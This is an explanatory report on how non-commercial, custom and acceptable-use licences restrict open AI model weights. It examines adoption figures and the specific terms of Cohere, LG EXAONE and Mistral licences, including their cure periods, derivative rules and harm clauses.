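# Non-commercial and custom licences as controls on open AI model weights

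## What a licence on model weights can restrict

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained numerical parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The weights usually come with a licence, in which the developer (the licensor) grants permission to use them and sets conditions. Some licences allow almost any use, while others forbid commercial use, particular uses such as fraud or weapons development, or both. Cohere in Canada, LG AI Research in South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Mistral in France have each released some of their models under restrictive licences. Once a developer has released the weights, it has little besides the licence to influence how people use the model.

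### Weights, copies and hosted services

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists one version of Meta's Llama 2 as having 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Most people download open model weights from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes how the files are then loaded. A small configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size. Software on the user's computer builds an empty network from that file, then loads the weights into it from large binary files. Once the files are on the user's disk, this process doesn't involve the developer.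 The user can copy, alter or share the files, and can run the model offline. If the developer deletes the download page, existing copies still work. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, compares releasing weights to letting a genie out of its bottle.

The operator of a hosted service keeps the weights on its own machines. Users send requests through a website or an API (a channel through which one program calls another), and the operator can refuse a request or close an account. RedMonk illustrates the difference with an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards on hosted frontier models blocked the company's requests for help during the attack, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model with no such restrictions. An attacker who had the GLM weights could have used them just as freely.

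Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) note in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that a licensor who runs a cloud service or an app store can enforce its terms by cutting off access, but one without such technical means has to rely on the threat of legal action.

Most people will use very large models through a hosting company, which has a name, an address and revenue. This makes a licence somewhat easier to enforce than it would be against a person running a model on a laptop. Kimi K3, for example, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk thinks it very unlikely that people will run it locally.

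### The vocabulary of licences

A permissive licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. The usual examples are Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences. Google's Gemma 4 31B is under Apache 2.0, according to *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026).

A non-commercial licence allows only uses that are not aimed at commercial gain, and each licence has its own definition of that. One example, from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, released under the Qwen Research License. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes its non-commercial category as limited to research purposes, which would exclude many hobbyists who make no money from the models.

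A custom licence is one that a developer wrote or adapted for its own models. Meta's Llama licence is the best known. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, it restricts commercial use above certain user thresholds and prohibits using Llama to train competing models. A licence can be both custom and non-commercial, as the Qwen Research License is. A developer can also use different licences for different models. Alibaba released the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but limited the 3 billion version to non-commercial use.

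A use restriction (often called a "behavioral use clause" in the literature) forbids a named use, whoever the user is. The licence of the language model BLOOM, for instance, forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Some developers, including Meta with Llama 3.1, list the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding by reference.

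Many licences also cover derivative models, because otherwise a small change to the weights would be enough to escape the restrictions. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, count a model as derived, such as a version of Llama further trained on medical questions, if it is made by training, compressing or merging another model's weights. Reusing only the architecture or the code does not count. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is a harder case because it need not involve copying weights. Ajibode and colleagues include it among the ways of producing a child model from a parent, but whether a licence covers distilled models depends on its terms.

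A gated download requires the user to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before getting the files. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a gated release under a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, in which the download page records each user's agreement to an acceptable use policy. A gate controls the first transfer of the weights and gives the developer a record of who agreed to what, but it does not control copies that recipients pass on to others.

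### Two aims that come apart

Developers restrict use mainly to protect revenue or to prevent harm. A company that has paid to train a model does not want a rival to sell it. Because both aims produce a list of prohibitions, licences that only protect revenue are easily mistaken for safety measures. The table shows how two simple licences, one that bars only commercial use and one that bars only harmful use, would affect four imaginary users.

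| | Commercial use | Non-commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless use** | A start-up sells a tool that sorts invoices. The non-commercial term forbids it; the use restriction allows it. | A student studies how the model handles grammar. Both allow it. |
| **Harmful use** | A gang sells a service that writes fraudulent e-mails. Both forbid it. | A hobbyist makes fake images to humiliate a neighbour. The non-commercial term allows it; the use restriction forbids it. |

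A licence that restricts only commercial use bars a start-up whose product would hurt nobody, but permits a hobbyist to use the model for harm if he charges nothing. Other laws may still prohibit what the hobbyist does, but the licence does not. For example, the South Korean company Upstage released its SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct model under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and contains no list of harmful purposes.

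A non-commercial term can prevent some of the harm that Contractor and colleagues had in mind, much of which comes from carelessness. One of their sample clauses bars the use of an image-captioning model in aids for blind people, because the model always produces a caption, even for objects it has never seen, and a wrong description could endanger someone's life. Another bars the use of a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States to make forecasts anywhere else. Companies releasing products are the most likely to make such mistakes at scale, and a non-commercial term does stop them. But it also stops every company whose product would have been fine, and it would not stop a volunteer from giving away the same faulty captioning tool.

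Many licences aim both to protect the developer's business and to prevent harm. Llama's user threshold and its ban on training competitors protect Meta's business, while its acceptable use policy addresses harm. An assessment of whether a licence works as a safety control therefore has to separate the two kinds of clause, because a developer that enforces the commercial terms vigorously may never have tried to enforce the rest.

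### Where use restrictions came from

Earlier software licences also tried to restrict how people use the software. The licence for JSON, a widely used data format, includes the condition that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues cite it as a warning, because most users can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil. The condition also breaks the Open Source Definition, the standard for what counts as open-source software, which forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour.

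"Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI", first released in 2020 and then presented at a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, proposed licences that prohibit specific uses. Companies and governments had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but none was directly enforceable, and legislation was slow. A worried developer could withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2 in 2019, but that gave up the benefits of sharing. A licence with specific prohibitions seemed to offer a middle course, and it could rely on existing law. To show that this was practical, the paper rewrote statements from an ethical declaration as licence clauses. For example, a principle against spreading lies and propaganda became a promise by the licensee not to use the technology for that purpose, and to put countermeasures in place if it happened unintentionally. Several of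 the paper's authors belonged to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) Initiative, which gave this family of licences its name.

Two releases in 2022 turned the proposal into common practice. BLOOM was a large multilingual language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face, told Analytics India Magazine that an open-source licence had not been possible for BLOOM because of how people might use such a model. BigScience wrote its own licence instead, and then a general version that any developer could adopt, OpenRAIL-M, dated 18 August 2022. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released at about the same time, used an adapted version. According to the RAIL Initiative, this version has a rewritten preamble and omits two of the use restrictions.

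The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets two conditions for a RAIL licence. It must restrict certain uses, and it must require anyone who redistributes the model, or a version of it, to impose at least the same restrictions on the next person. "Open" in OpenRAIL means that the licence otherwise permits free use and redistribution. Without the requirement to pass on the restrictions, a single redistribution could free the model from them. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that licence terms often disappear in redistribution anyway.

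Licences soon contained many different clauses restricting how a model could be used. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their other clauses differed. One developer interviewed for the paper had avoided modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the variants apart.

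### How common restrictive terms are

RAIL licences spread fast at first. McDuff and colleagues found that their share of Hugging Face repositories with a stated licence rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, when 41,700 repositories used them. These shares count every repository equally, regardless of how much it is used. By downloads, RAIL licences came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

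Longpre and colleagues provide the most recent broad count weighted by use. They sampled the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. The sample contains 2,875 models, which account for about half of the site's downloads. The shares for 2025 were as follows.

| Licence type | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Open use | 55.1% |
| No documented licence | 31.2% |
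| Acceptable use policy | 9.7% |
| Attribution requirement | 3.0% |

If these categories do not overlap, everything else, including non-commercial licences, accounts for only about 1%. Gated models, which can carry any licence, made up about 3.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues' figures show a modest fall in the open-use share, though they describe it as a steep decline. The 2025 share was about nine-tenths of its level in the years before, but slightly above the 54.1% of 2023. The share under acceptable use policies also fell, from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025.

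Permissive licences also lead in narrower counts from 2026. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) covers models for software work, and Apache 2.0 and MIT dominate its licence figures, which run to May 2026. Stanford HAI counted only notable models, 95 of them for 2025. The most common form of release was API access, with 45 models. Unrestricted open weights came second, ahead of both restricted and non-commercial open weights.

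Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found the licence field empty for more than half. Jewitt and colleagues point out that when a work has copyright and its owner grants no licence, the owner keeps all rights. On paper, then, some of the most restricted models on Hugging Face are those whose uploaders left the licence field blank, though many users probably take a missing licence as permission.

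In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 3,988 models that public software projects used as of February 2025. They found AI-specific licences more often on models from companies than on models from individuals. Large developers have recently both tightened and loosened their licences. RedMonk reports that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, K2. Alibaba released the 27 billion parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but kept commercial restrictions on the largest version.

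Several of the newest custom terms concern money. According to the reference page *AI Open Weight Models*, the terms for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, require a separate commercial licence for anyone who sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Mistral Large 4 has a similar rule without the threshold. The Kimi rule is a sensible way to collect fees from hosting companies, but it does not address misuse. It would not affect a malicious hobbyist or a small start-up.

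### Five questions for judging a licence

Contractor and colleagues advised licensors to ask how they would detect a violation, what its consequences might be, and how they could enforce the licence. Judging a licence as a control on what people do with a model requires a few more questions, and their order matters.

1. **What does the licence forbid?** If the text does not cover the harmful use, nothing later can help. A bare non-commercial term fails here for the hobbyist.
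2. **Does it bind the person who has the weights?** RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights at all, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to anything.
3. **Can anyone see a breach?** Contractor and colleagues observe that a licensor can spot unlicensed use of an online photo far more easily than unlicensed use of a spelling corrector. A model running on a private computer is more like the spelling corrector.
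4. **Does anyone act on it?** The licensor, or someone it appoints, has to complain, negotiate or sue, and pay for doing so.
5. **Does behaviour change?** A "no" to any of the first four questions takes away most of the legal threat, but some people comply without one. Large organisations have lawyers who review licence terms before anyone installs the software, and Contractor and colleagues expect such organisations to police themselves to avoid the risk of litigation. A term that nobody would ever enforce can therefore still keep a bank from using a model, while a fraudster never opens the licence file.

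## What Cohere and LG allow and forbid

Cohere and LG both at first gave away weights for non-commercial use and sold permission for any other use. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, added a policy on forbidden uses to a standard Creative Commons licence. LG AI Research, the South Korean conglomerate's AI laboratory, wrote its own licence for its EXAONE models. In 2026 both companies released their main general-purpose models under Apache 2.0, which removed the rules on harmful use as well as those on commercial use. The restrictive licences still apply to many earlier models, and Cohere returned to a non-commercial licence for a new model in September 2026.

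### Cohere's non-commercial models

Command R, a language model with 35 billion parameters, came out in March 2024. Cohere Labs, Cohere's research laboratory, licenses it under CC-BY-NC and requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, according to its model card (the page that describes the model on Hugging Face). The cards of larger models, including Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus* and *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*, list the same terms. So do those of later models in its multilingual Aya family, such as Aya Expanse, although the first Aya model was under Apache 2.0.

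Command A is a gated download, and users have to share their contact details to get it.

After a user asked for an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, Cohere explained its choice in a Hugging Face discussion headed *License*. Cohere said it wanted researchers and developers to experiment and build, but only non-commercially. It picked a Creative Commons licence because people already knew those licences and other machine learning models had used them. Cohere did not mention misuse in its reply.

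A business that wants to use one of these models has to pay. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* describes two ways to do so for the earlier Command models, buying a separate enterprise licence or using Cohere's API. When Command A came out, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Cohere offered it commercially at "contact us" prices and called it open weights but "very much not open source".

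### What counts as non-commercial

Cohere's *C4AI CC BY NC License* reproduces the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 text and adds a short addendum. Users may copy, share and modify the material worldwide and free of charge, but only for non-commercial purposes. Anyone who shares it must credit the creator, keep the notices, state any changes and include or link to the licence.

NonCommercial means "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This definition depends on the purpose of the use, not on who the user is, so a charity can break the term and a company can sometimes comply with it. Three cases show how much the word "primarily" leaves open.

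If a university's linguistics department runs Command A to study how it handles Arabic grammar and publishes the results, the study is not commercial just because the university charges fees and pays its researchers. Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the definition of NonCommercial includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce. The work would probably count as commercial if a software company paid the department to tune the model for a product.

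**A company's internal trial.** An insurer runs Command A on its own servers for two weeks to see whether it can summarise claims. Nobody buys the summaries and no customer sees them, but the insurer wants to find out whether the model would save it money, which is a commercial advantage. It could reply that any advantage would come from using the model later, under a paid licence. VentureBeat similarly thought developers could freely "evaluate" the earlier Command models. The insurer's case is stronger if it tests the model on old claims than if it uses the model on new ones that staff would otherwise have summarised. A cautious lawyer would still advise asking Cohere first or running the trial through the API.

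A student builds a free recipe app on Command R and shows advertisements in it. The advertisers' payments count as monetary compensation, because the licence's definition covers compensation from anyone, not only from the app's users. If the advertisements cover part of the server bill, the student can argue that the app's main aim is to help people cook. If the student built the app to earn advertising money, the use is commercial. The licence sets no revenue threshold, so whether the use is commercial depends on the student's motive, which Cohere would find hard to prove.

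Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial report published* (2009) presents a survey of how people understand the term "noncommercial", which included a random sample of US internet users. Its later guidance accepts that there are grey areas but reports few conflicts between licensors and users, though courts have had to interpret the term in disputes over other kinds of work. That record is only mildly reassuring for AI models, because most Creative Commons works are things like photographs and articles, and few companies would build a whole product on one of those.

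In version 4.0, Creative Commons also moved the non-commercial restriction from the list of licence conditions to the grant of permission, because it regarded the restriction as a limit on what the licensor grants. A company that sells access to Command A has therefore gone outside its permission, which is more serious than forgetting to credit Cohere.

The one exception is that exchanging the weights for other copyrighted files, as people do on file-sharing networks, counts as non-commercial if no money changes hands. The licence therefore expressly allows one way the weights could spread without Cohere's knowledge.

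### Cohere's list of forbidden uses

Cohere's rules against harmful uses come from a separate web page, the acceptable use policy of Cohere Labs, which requires users to obey the law and then lists six prohibited categories:

- violence, threats, hate speech, and the targeting of people for protected characteristics
- harassment and abuse of individuals or groups
- sexual exploitation, including material that abuses children
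- collecting, disclosing or inferring sensitive personal information without legal authority or the required consent
- fraud and deception, including phishing, fake reviews, deepfakes and deliberate misinformation
- generating synthetic data for commercial purposes

The last category protects Cohere's business. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates, often to train another model. Cohere forbids generating it commercially to train, improve or benchmark models derived from Cohere's models, or related products and services. This makes the insurer's trial riskier, because using Command A's summaries to benchmark a product the insurer plans to sell could fall under the ban.

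The other five categories cover much ordinary abuse, but the policy does not name weapons development or malware, which are among the uses that worry governments most. A person who used Command A to write ransomware would probably breach the general duty to obey the law, and perhaps the fraud clause, but Cohere would have to rely on one of those. A user in a country with weak computer crime laws might not breach the general duty.

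The policy has no exception for safety research either. A researcher who has the model write phishing e-mails to measure how convincing they are, but never sends them, is probably safe because the policy forbids the "propagation" of phishing. A university's lawyers might still want written confirmation.

Users also may not "allow others" to use the models in these ways. Anyone who runs a public chatbot on Command R is therefore responsible to some extent for what visitors do with it. Cohere does not specify how closely the operator must monitor visitors, or whether one missed case is a breach.

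### Modified models and outputs

Creative Commons wrote its licence for works such as music, films and databases, and its terms are hard to apply to a neural network. Under the licence, a modified work counts as "Adapted Material" only if making it required the copyright owner's permission. Whether a fine-tuned version of Command A is Adapted Material therefore depends on whether copyright protects the weights, which is unsettled. Cohere's policy refers more broadly to "model derivatives", but does not define the term.

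If copyright applies, a user may publish a fine-tuned Command A for non-commercial purposes. The user can choose a licence for their own contribution, as long as it doesn't stop recipients from complying with Cohere's terms. Cohere also offers the original licence directly to everyone who receives the files, whoever passed them on. A fine-tuned model labelled MIT would therefore still contain material that Cohere has licensed only for non-commercial use.

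The Creative Commons text does not address a model's outputs, but Cohere's policy does. Its fraud clause forbids misrepresenting generated content as human-created, and its last clause bans commercial synthetic data. The term "synthetic data" clearly covers 100,000 sample conversations that a company generates to train a customer service bot, but its limits are unclear. A short story fits the term less naturally, though a writer who ran the model to produce a story for sale would still have to explain why that use was non-commercial.

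### Losing the licence and getting it back

A user who breaks Cohere's licence automatically loses all rights under it, even if Cohere sends no notice or doesn't know about the breach. The rights return automatically if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it. After that, only Cohere can restore them.

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that one of its teams has put Command A into a paid product. If it removes the model on 20 March, its rights return that day, and it can use Command A for non-commercial research without asking anyone. Cohere can still seek compensation for the period of the breach. If the company waits until May to remove the model, it needs Cohere's express permission to use it again.

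The 30-day cure period suits careless users, who can fix a breach without negotiating. It suits Cohere less well, because the period starts when the user discovers the breach, a date that may be known only to the user. The rule also works better for commercial breaches than for harmful ones. A company can withdraw a product, but it is hard to see how someone would "cure" a phishing campaign after the victims have lost their money.

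Cohere's licence grant is irrevocable, so the company cannot take it away from users who comply with its terms, even if it stops distributing the model. In April 2026, for example, Cohere shut off the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse on its own service (Cohere, *Release Notes*, 2026), but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The licence names no governing law and no court, so a dispute would begin with an argument about where to hear it.

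### Whether Cohere could add its policy

Cohere's addendum makes permission "subject to" compliance with the acceptable use policy. Two clauses in the Creative Commons text might at first seem to prevent this.

One licence clause forbids anyone who receives the material and passes it on from imposing "additional or different terms" that restrict what later recipients may do with it. Cohere owns the model and grants the licence, so the clause does not stop it from choosing stricter terms at the outset.

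The other clause treats any agreement not stated in the licence as separate from it. If Cohere had only posted its policy on a website, a user could have argued that breaking the policy did not breach the licence. Cohere avoided that problem by writing the addendum into the document and defining "Public License" to include it. As written, a breach of the policy is a breach of the licence and triggers automatic termination. The policy also extends to each new recipient of the weights, because the offer they get from Cohere includes the addendum.

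A third clause limits the addendum by exempting any use that the law allows without permission from the licence's conditions. If a country's law lets researchers copy a model for text and data analysis, for example, they do not need the licence, and Cohere cannot use it to hold them to the policy.

Cohere's real difficulty is the licence's name. Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* acknowledges that the organisation can't prevent separate agreements, since it is not a party to the licences; the organisation does, however, control its trademarks. Creative Commons (2015) strongly advised against changing its licences, and told anyone who edits the text or adds terms of use not to call the result a Creative Commons licence. Cohere appears to have done so by heading its document "Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 International Public License with Acceptable Use Addendum"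 and giving the licence as CC-BY-NC on its model cards. Breaching the naming policy would not by itself free users from the addendum, but it does confuse them. Someone who knows the standard licence will assume that Cohere's has no use restrictions, and software that reads only the licence label will miss the addendum. In the Hugging Face discussion where Cohere defended its choice, a participant later asked what the "acceptable use addendum" was.

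Another weakness of the addendum is that it links to a web page without giving a date or version number. If Cohere changed the policy there, the licence does not specify which version would apply to a user who downloaded Command R in 2024.

### Cohere's change of licence

Cohere began publishing new weights under Apache 2.0 in 2026. The dates and terms below come from its model cards, release notes and announcements.

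| Model | Release | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | March 2024 | CC-BY-NC with acceptable use policy |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | CC-BY-NC with acceptable use policy |
| Command A | March 2025 | CC-BY-NC with acceptable use policy |
| Command A Reasoning, Command A Translate | August 2025 | CC-BY-NC with acceptable use policy |
| Transcribe (speech recognition) | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
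| Command A+ | May 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| North Mini Code | June 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Transcribe Arabic | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| North Small Translate | September 2026 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

The most important of these is Command A+, a general model with 218 billion parameters. It was the first of Cohere's main Command models to get an Apache licence. VentureBeat, citing a post by Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, reported the licence as a first for the company, but the release notes show that Transcribe had it two months earlier, and the first Aya model had it before that. Gomez credited his co-founder Nick Frosst with championing the decision.

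When it announced the model, Cohere (2026) gave sovereignty as its reason, meaning that governments and companies should be able to own and control the AI they depend on. It promised customers predictable costs, no licensing restrictions and no dependence on a single supplier. A non-commercial licence would have undermined that pitch, because a power company is unlikely to feel in control of a model it needs Cohere's permission to run.

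The change also ended Cohere's rules on harmful use for anyone who downloads the model. According to Cohere's *Command A+* (2026), customers who use a Cohere deployment are still subject to the company's usage policy, while the weights on Hugging Face are under Apache 2.0. Someone planning a phishing campaign can avoid the policy by downloading the weights. Phishing would still be illegal, but it wouldn't breach the licence.

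Cohere returned to CC BY-NC 4.0 for its newest open-weight release, a translation model. *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) offers the model for research and non-commercial use. Cohere does not explain the return to that licence. One possible reason is that the restriction protects two sources of income. RWS, a language technology company that developed the model with Cohere, sells access to it through its own translation product, and Cohere invites enterprises to consider commercial licences.

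Safety probably isn't why Cohere forbids commercial use of North Small Translate. Command A+ is about the same size and can do far more than translate, yet anyone may use it commercially. Cohere's *North Small Translate* documentation lists the Creative Commons licence for the downloaded weights and applies the usage policy only to Cohere's hosted version. If the weights come with only the standard Creative Commons text, a hobbyist could use them to translate scam messages for fun without breaking the licence.

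### LG's EXAONE licences

LG released EXAONE 3.0 in August 2024 and published the weights of one 7.8-billion-parameter version for non-commercial research. Maginative's *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* praised the model's performance in Korean but complained that the licence severely restricted its use.

An early version of LG's licence is numbered 1.0. Copies of EXAONE 3.0 come with the *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1*, which LG also used for EXAONE Deep, a group of reasoning models from 2025. In July 2025 LG released EXAONE 4.0 with version 1.2, and it announced "more flexible licensing" on the model page *EXAONE 4.0 1.2B GGUF*.

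The biggest change was to the ownership of outputs. Under version 1.1, LG claimed to own whatever the model produced, so a researcher who had EXAONE draft a paragraph or generate test questions was using LG's property with LG's permission. Users objected. Few universities would want a company to own part of a student's thesis. In LG's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, the company "claims no rights in Output" and makes the user solely responsible for it.

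LG keeps some control of outputs, because users still may not put them to commercial use. Suppose a doctoral student uses EXAONE 4.0 to write 10,000 Korean quiz questions. LG no longer claims to own the questions, and the student can publish them alongside a paper but can't sell them as a textbook. The change mostly affects what LG can do about other people. If it had owned the questions, and a court had accepted that, it could have objected to anyone who copied them, whereas now it can only hold the student to the licence.

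Version 1.2 also allows educational use, whereas EXAONE 3.0 was licensed for research. The new version expressly permits teaching, testing, evaluation and non-commercial competitions. The insurer's trial is no easier to justify under LG's terms than under Cohere's, because LG allows evaluation only for research or education and forbids developing any product or service that generates revenue "directly or indirectly". This clearly rules out an app that earns money from advertising, so the student with the recipe app would have a weaker argument under LG's terms than under the Creative Commons definition.

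### Competing models, names and derivatives

LG forbids using EXAONE, its derivatives or its outputs to develop or improve models that compete with LG's own. The ban covers distillation, since that involves training another model on EXAONE's outputs, and it applies to non-commercial users too. The licence does not define competition, but LG makes general language models, reasoning models and models that handle images. A university team that trained a good Korean chatbot on EXAONE's outputs might well be competing with LG, even if it gave the chatbot away. This may be the most troublesome clause for academic researchers, since much of their work is building better models.

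A user may modify EXAONE for research or education and share the result with a copy of the licence. The modified model's name must begin with "EXAONE". This gives LG publicity and makes the models of users who comply easy to find with a search, but someone who wanted to hide a breach would choose another name.

LG no longer claims to own the model's outputs, but its licence still makes all modifications of the model LG's exclusive property, including those that users create. A hospital that fine-tuned EXAONE on medical questions for research would, under LG's terms, own none of the resulting model. Cohere's licence does not claim ownership of modifications.

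LG's licence is carelessly drafted in places. One clause lets users distribute the model with a copy of the licence, while another lists "external distribution" among the things that need LG's written consent. Distribution for research and education is probably allowed, but users have to work that out themselves. LG also forbids attempts to derive the model's "underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure", except where the law permits them. This clause is standard for closed-source software but makes little sense for open weights, because researchers download models partly to study how they work, and the files themselves reveal the model's structure.

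### LG's rules on harm

LG's licence itself contains broad rules on harmful use. Users may not do anything illegal or fraudulent with EXAONE, spread misinformation, create discriminatory or abusive content, or infringe other people's rights. A final clause bans any use that causes physical, mental, emotional or financial harm to individuals, organisations or communities.

Such broad wording leaves few gaps. LG would not need to name ransomware or weapons, because the terms already cover financial and physical harm. But they also cover much innocent behaviour. An accurate report on a restaurant's hygiene, written with EXAONE's help, could cost the owner money. LG also forbids using the model to "generate" false information, which every language model sometimes does, whatever its user intended. Nobody can fully comply with these rules, so what they forbid in practice depends on when LG chooses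 to object. The old JSON condition about good and evil had the same weakness.

### Ending the licence and settling disputes

LG kept much more power over its users than Cohere did. It can end its licence at any time, "with or without cause", and gives users no period in which to fix a breach. After termination, users must stop using the model, destroy every copy, including backups, and confirm this to LG in writing. LG can also change the terms by posting a new version on its website, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the changes. A research group that began a three-year project on EXAONE 4.0 would have no assurance that it could finish.

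The user must also cover LG's losses and legal costs if someone brings a claim over the user's work with the model. That gives an institution's lawyers a good reason to refuse the licence, even for harmless research.

Korean law governs LG's agreement. A single arbitrator in Seoul hears disputes in English under the rules of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board. This gives more certainty than Cohere's terms, which don't address these matters. The arrangement suits a dispute with a company better than one with an individual user abroad, whom LG would first have to identify.

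Commercial users need either a separate agreement with LG or access through a company that already has one. LG's model page for *EXAONE-4.0-32B-GGUF* directs visitors to FriendliAI, a hosting service with a commercial licence.

### K-EXAONE and the move to Apache 2.0

K-EXAONE is LG's entry in a South Korean government project to develop national foundation models, which are large general models that others build applications on. The first K-EXAONE had 236 billion parameters. On 31 July 2026, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, its newest major open-weight model, which has 750 billion parameters. It used the Apache 2.0 licence instead of the earlier model's licence. LG said the change was meant to "further promote openness and adoption" and that companies could now use the model commercially without restriction.

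Under Apache 2.0, LG sets no naming rule for K-EXAONE 2.0, does not ban competing models and makes no claim to users' modifications. A rival can fine-tune the model, rename it and sell it, as long as it keeps the notices that the licence requires. LG also gave up its rules on harm. In the same announcement, LG stresses the model's safety, citing an average score of 94.6 on two safety tests, against 89.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. That score describes the model as released, and Apache 2.0 allows anyone to retrain it, including to remove the behaviour that earned the score.

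## What Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute allow and forbid

Mistral, a French AI company, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, have both alternated between open and restrictive licences. Between 2024 and 2026 Mistral restricted business use, then use by large companies, then use by companies that sell access to models. None of these licences came with a list of harmful uses. TII first asked for a share of its users' revenue, dropped that demand within days, and later added a short policy against misuse.

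### Codestral and the Non-Production License

Mistral released its early models, such as Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0. On 29 May 2024 it released Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model for writing code, under its own Mistral AI Non-Production License. Mistral AI (2024) explained that other businesses were building "high-margin products" with its models, sometimes without contributing to Mistral's own success, research or independence. It promised to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0. In the announcement, Mistral praised openness and did not mention misuse.

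The licence allows testing, research, personal use and evaluation in "Non-Production Environments". It forbids supplying the model to others in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, whether as a hosted service or as part of another program. In *Codestral*, Willison called it "extremely restrictive".

Software engineers say a system is in production once people depend on it for real work. Suppose a firm with 40 programmers makes booking software for hotels. Two of them install Codestral on a spare server, ask it to complete functions from an old project, check the results and delete them. The licence allows this. The results are good, so the firm leaves the server running, and a month later all 40 programmers use Codestral every day.

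The firm has now broken the licence, even though it has not sold Codestral or given customers access to it. ETCentric, a media technology news site, quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the licence makes an exception for development but bans "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities". The software is the same as it was during the test, but staff now rely on it, which can happen gradually without anyone deciding to end the trial.

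The firm could also breach the licence during the test. If one of the two programmers copies Codestral's fix for a real bug into the booking software, the firm is using the model's output commercially, which is forbidden, according to ETCentric. A year later, probably nobody could tell which lines came from the model. On Hugging Face, a company web developer, nib12345, asked about using Codestral's code in a commercial website, under the title *Can I use the model's output code to develop software*. The answer quoted the licence's usage limits and advised staying away from these models.

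A firm that wants to use this version of Codestral for more than testing has to ask Mistral for another licence, which Mistral can refuse. Mistral retired the model from its own service in June 2025, according to its *Codestral* (2024) documentation.

### Mistral's Research License

Mistral released Mistral Large 2, a general model with 123 billion parameters, on 24 July 2024 under a different licence, the Mistral AI Research License. The licence appears on the model's Hugging Face page as a gate that users pass before downloading.

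This licence allows only "Research Purposes", which it defines narrowly. The use must be solely for personal, scientific or academic research. It must also be non-profit and non-commercial, with no direct or indirect connection to business operations. Mistral AI adds some examples of what does not qualify:

- anything that a company's employees or contractors do with the model as part of their daily tasks
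- any test or proof of concept intended to generate revenue
- any distribution by a commercial entity, even for free.

The insurer that wanted to try Command A on its claims had an arguable case under Cohere's licence. It would have almost no case under the licence for Mistral Large 2, because a trial by an insurer's staff is connected to the insurer's business. The hotel software firm could test Codestral under the Non-Production License but could not run the same test on Mistral Large 2. Even a company scientist who planned to publish everything would have a problem, because research is that scientist's daily task. A university linguist could do the same study without asking permission.

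Mistral's licence also forbids the recipe app with advertisements. Its student author could argue under the Creative Commons text that the advertising was secondary, but Mistral's definition excludes even an indirect connection to commercial activity.

#### Harmful uses

The Research License does not list any harmful uses, but it indirectly rules out many of them because they are not research. A hobbyist who used Mistral Large 2 to write abusive messages to a neighbour would breach it, whereas the standard Creative Commons non-commercial licence would allow this. But someone who had the model write malware out of curiosity could claim to be doing personal research, and the licence has no separate rule about malware.

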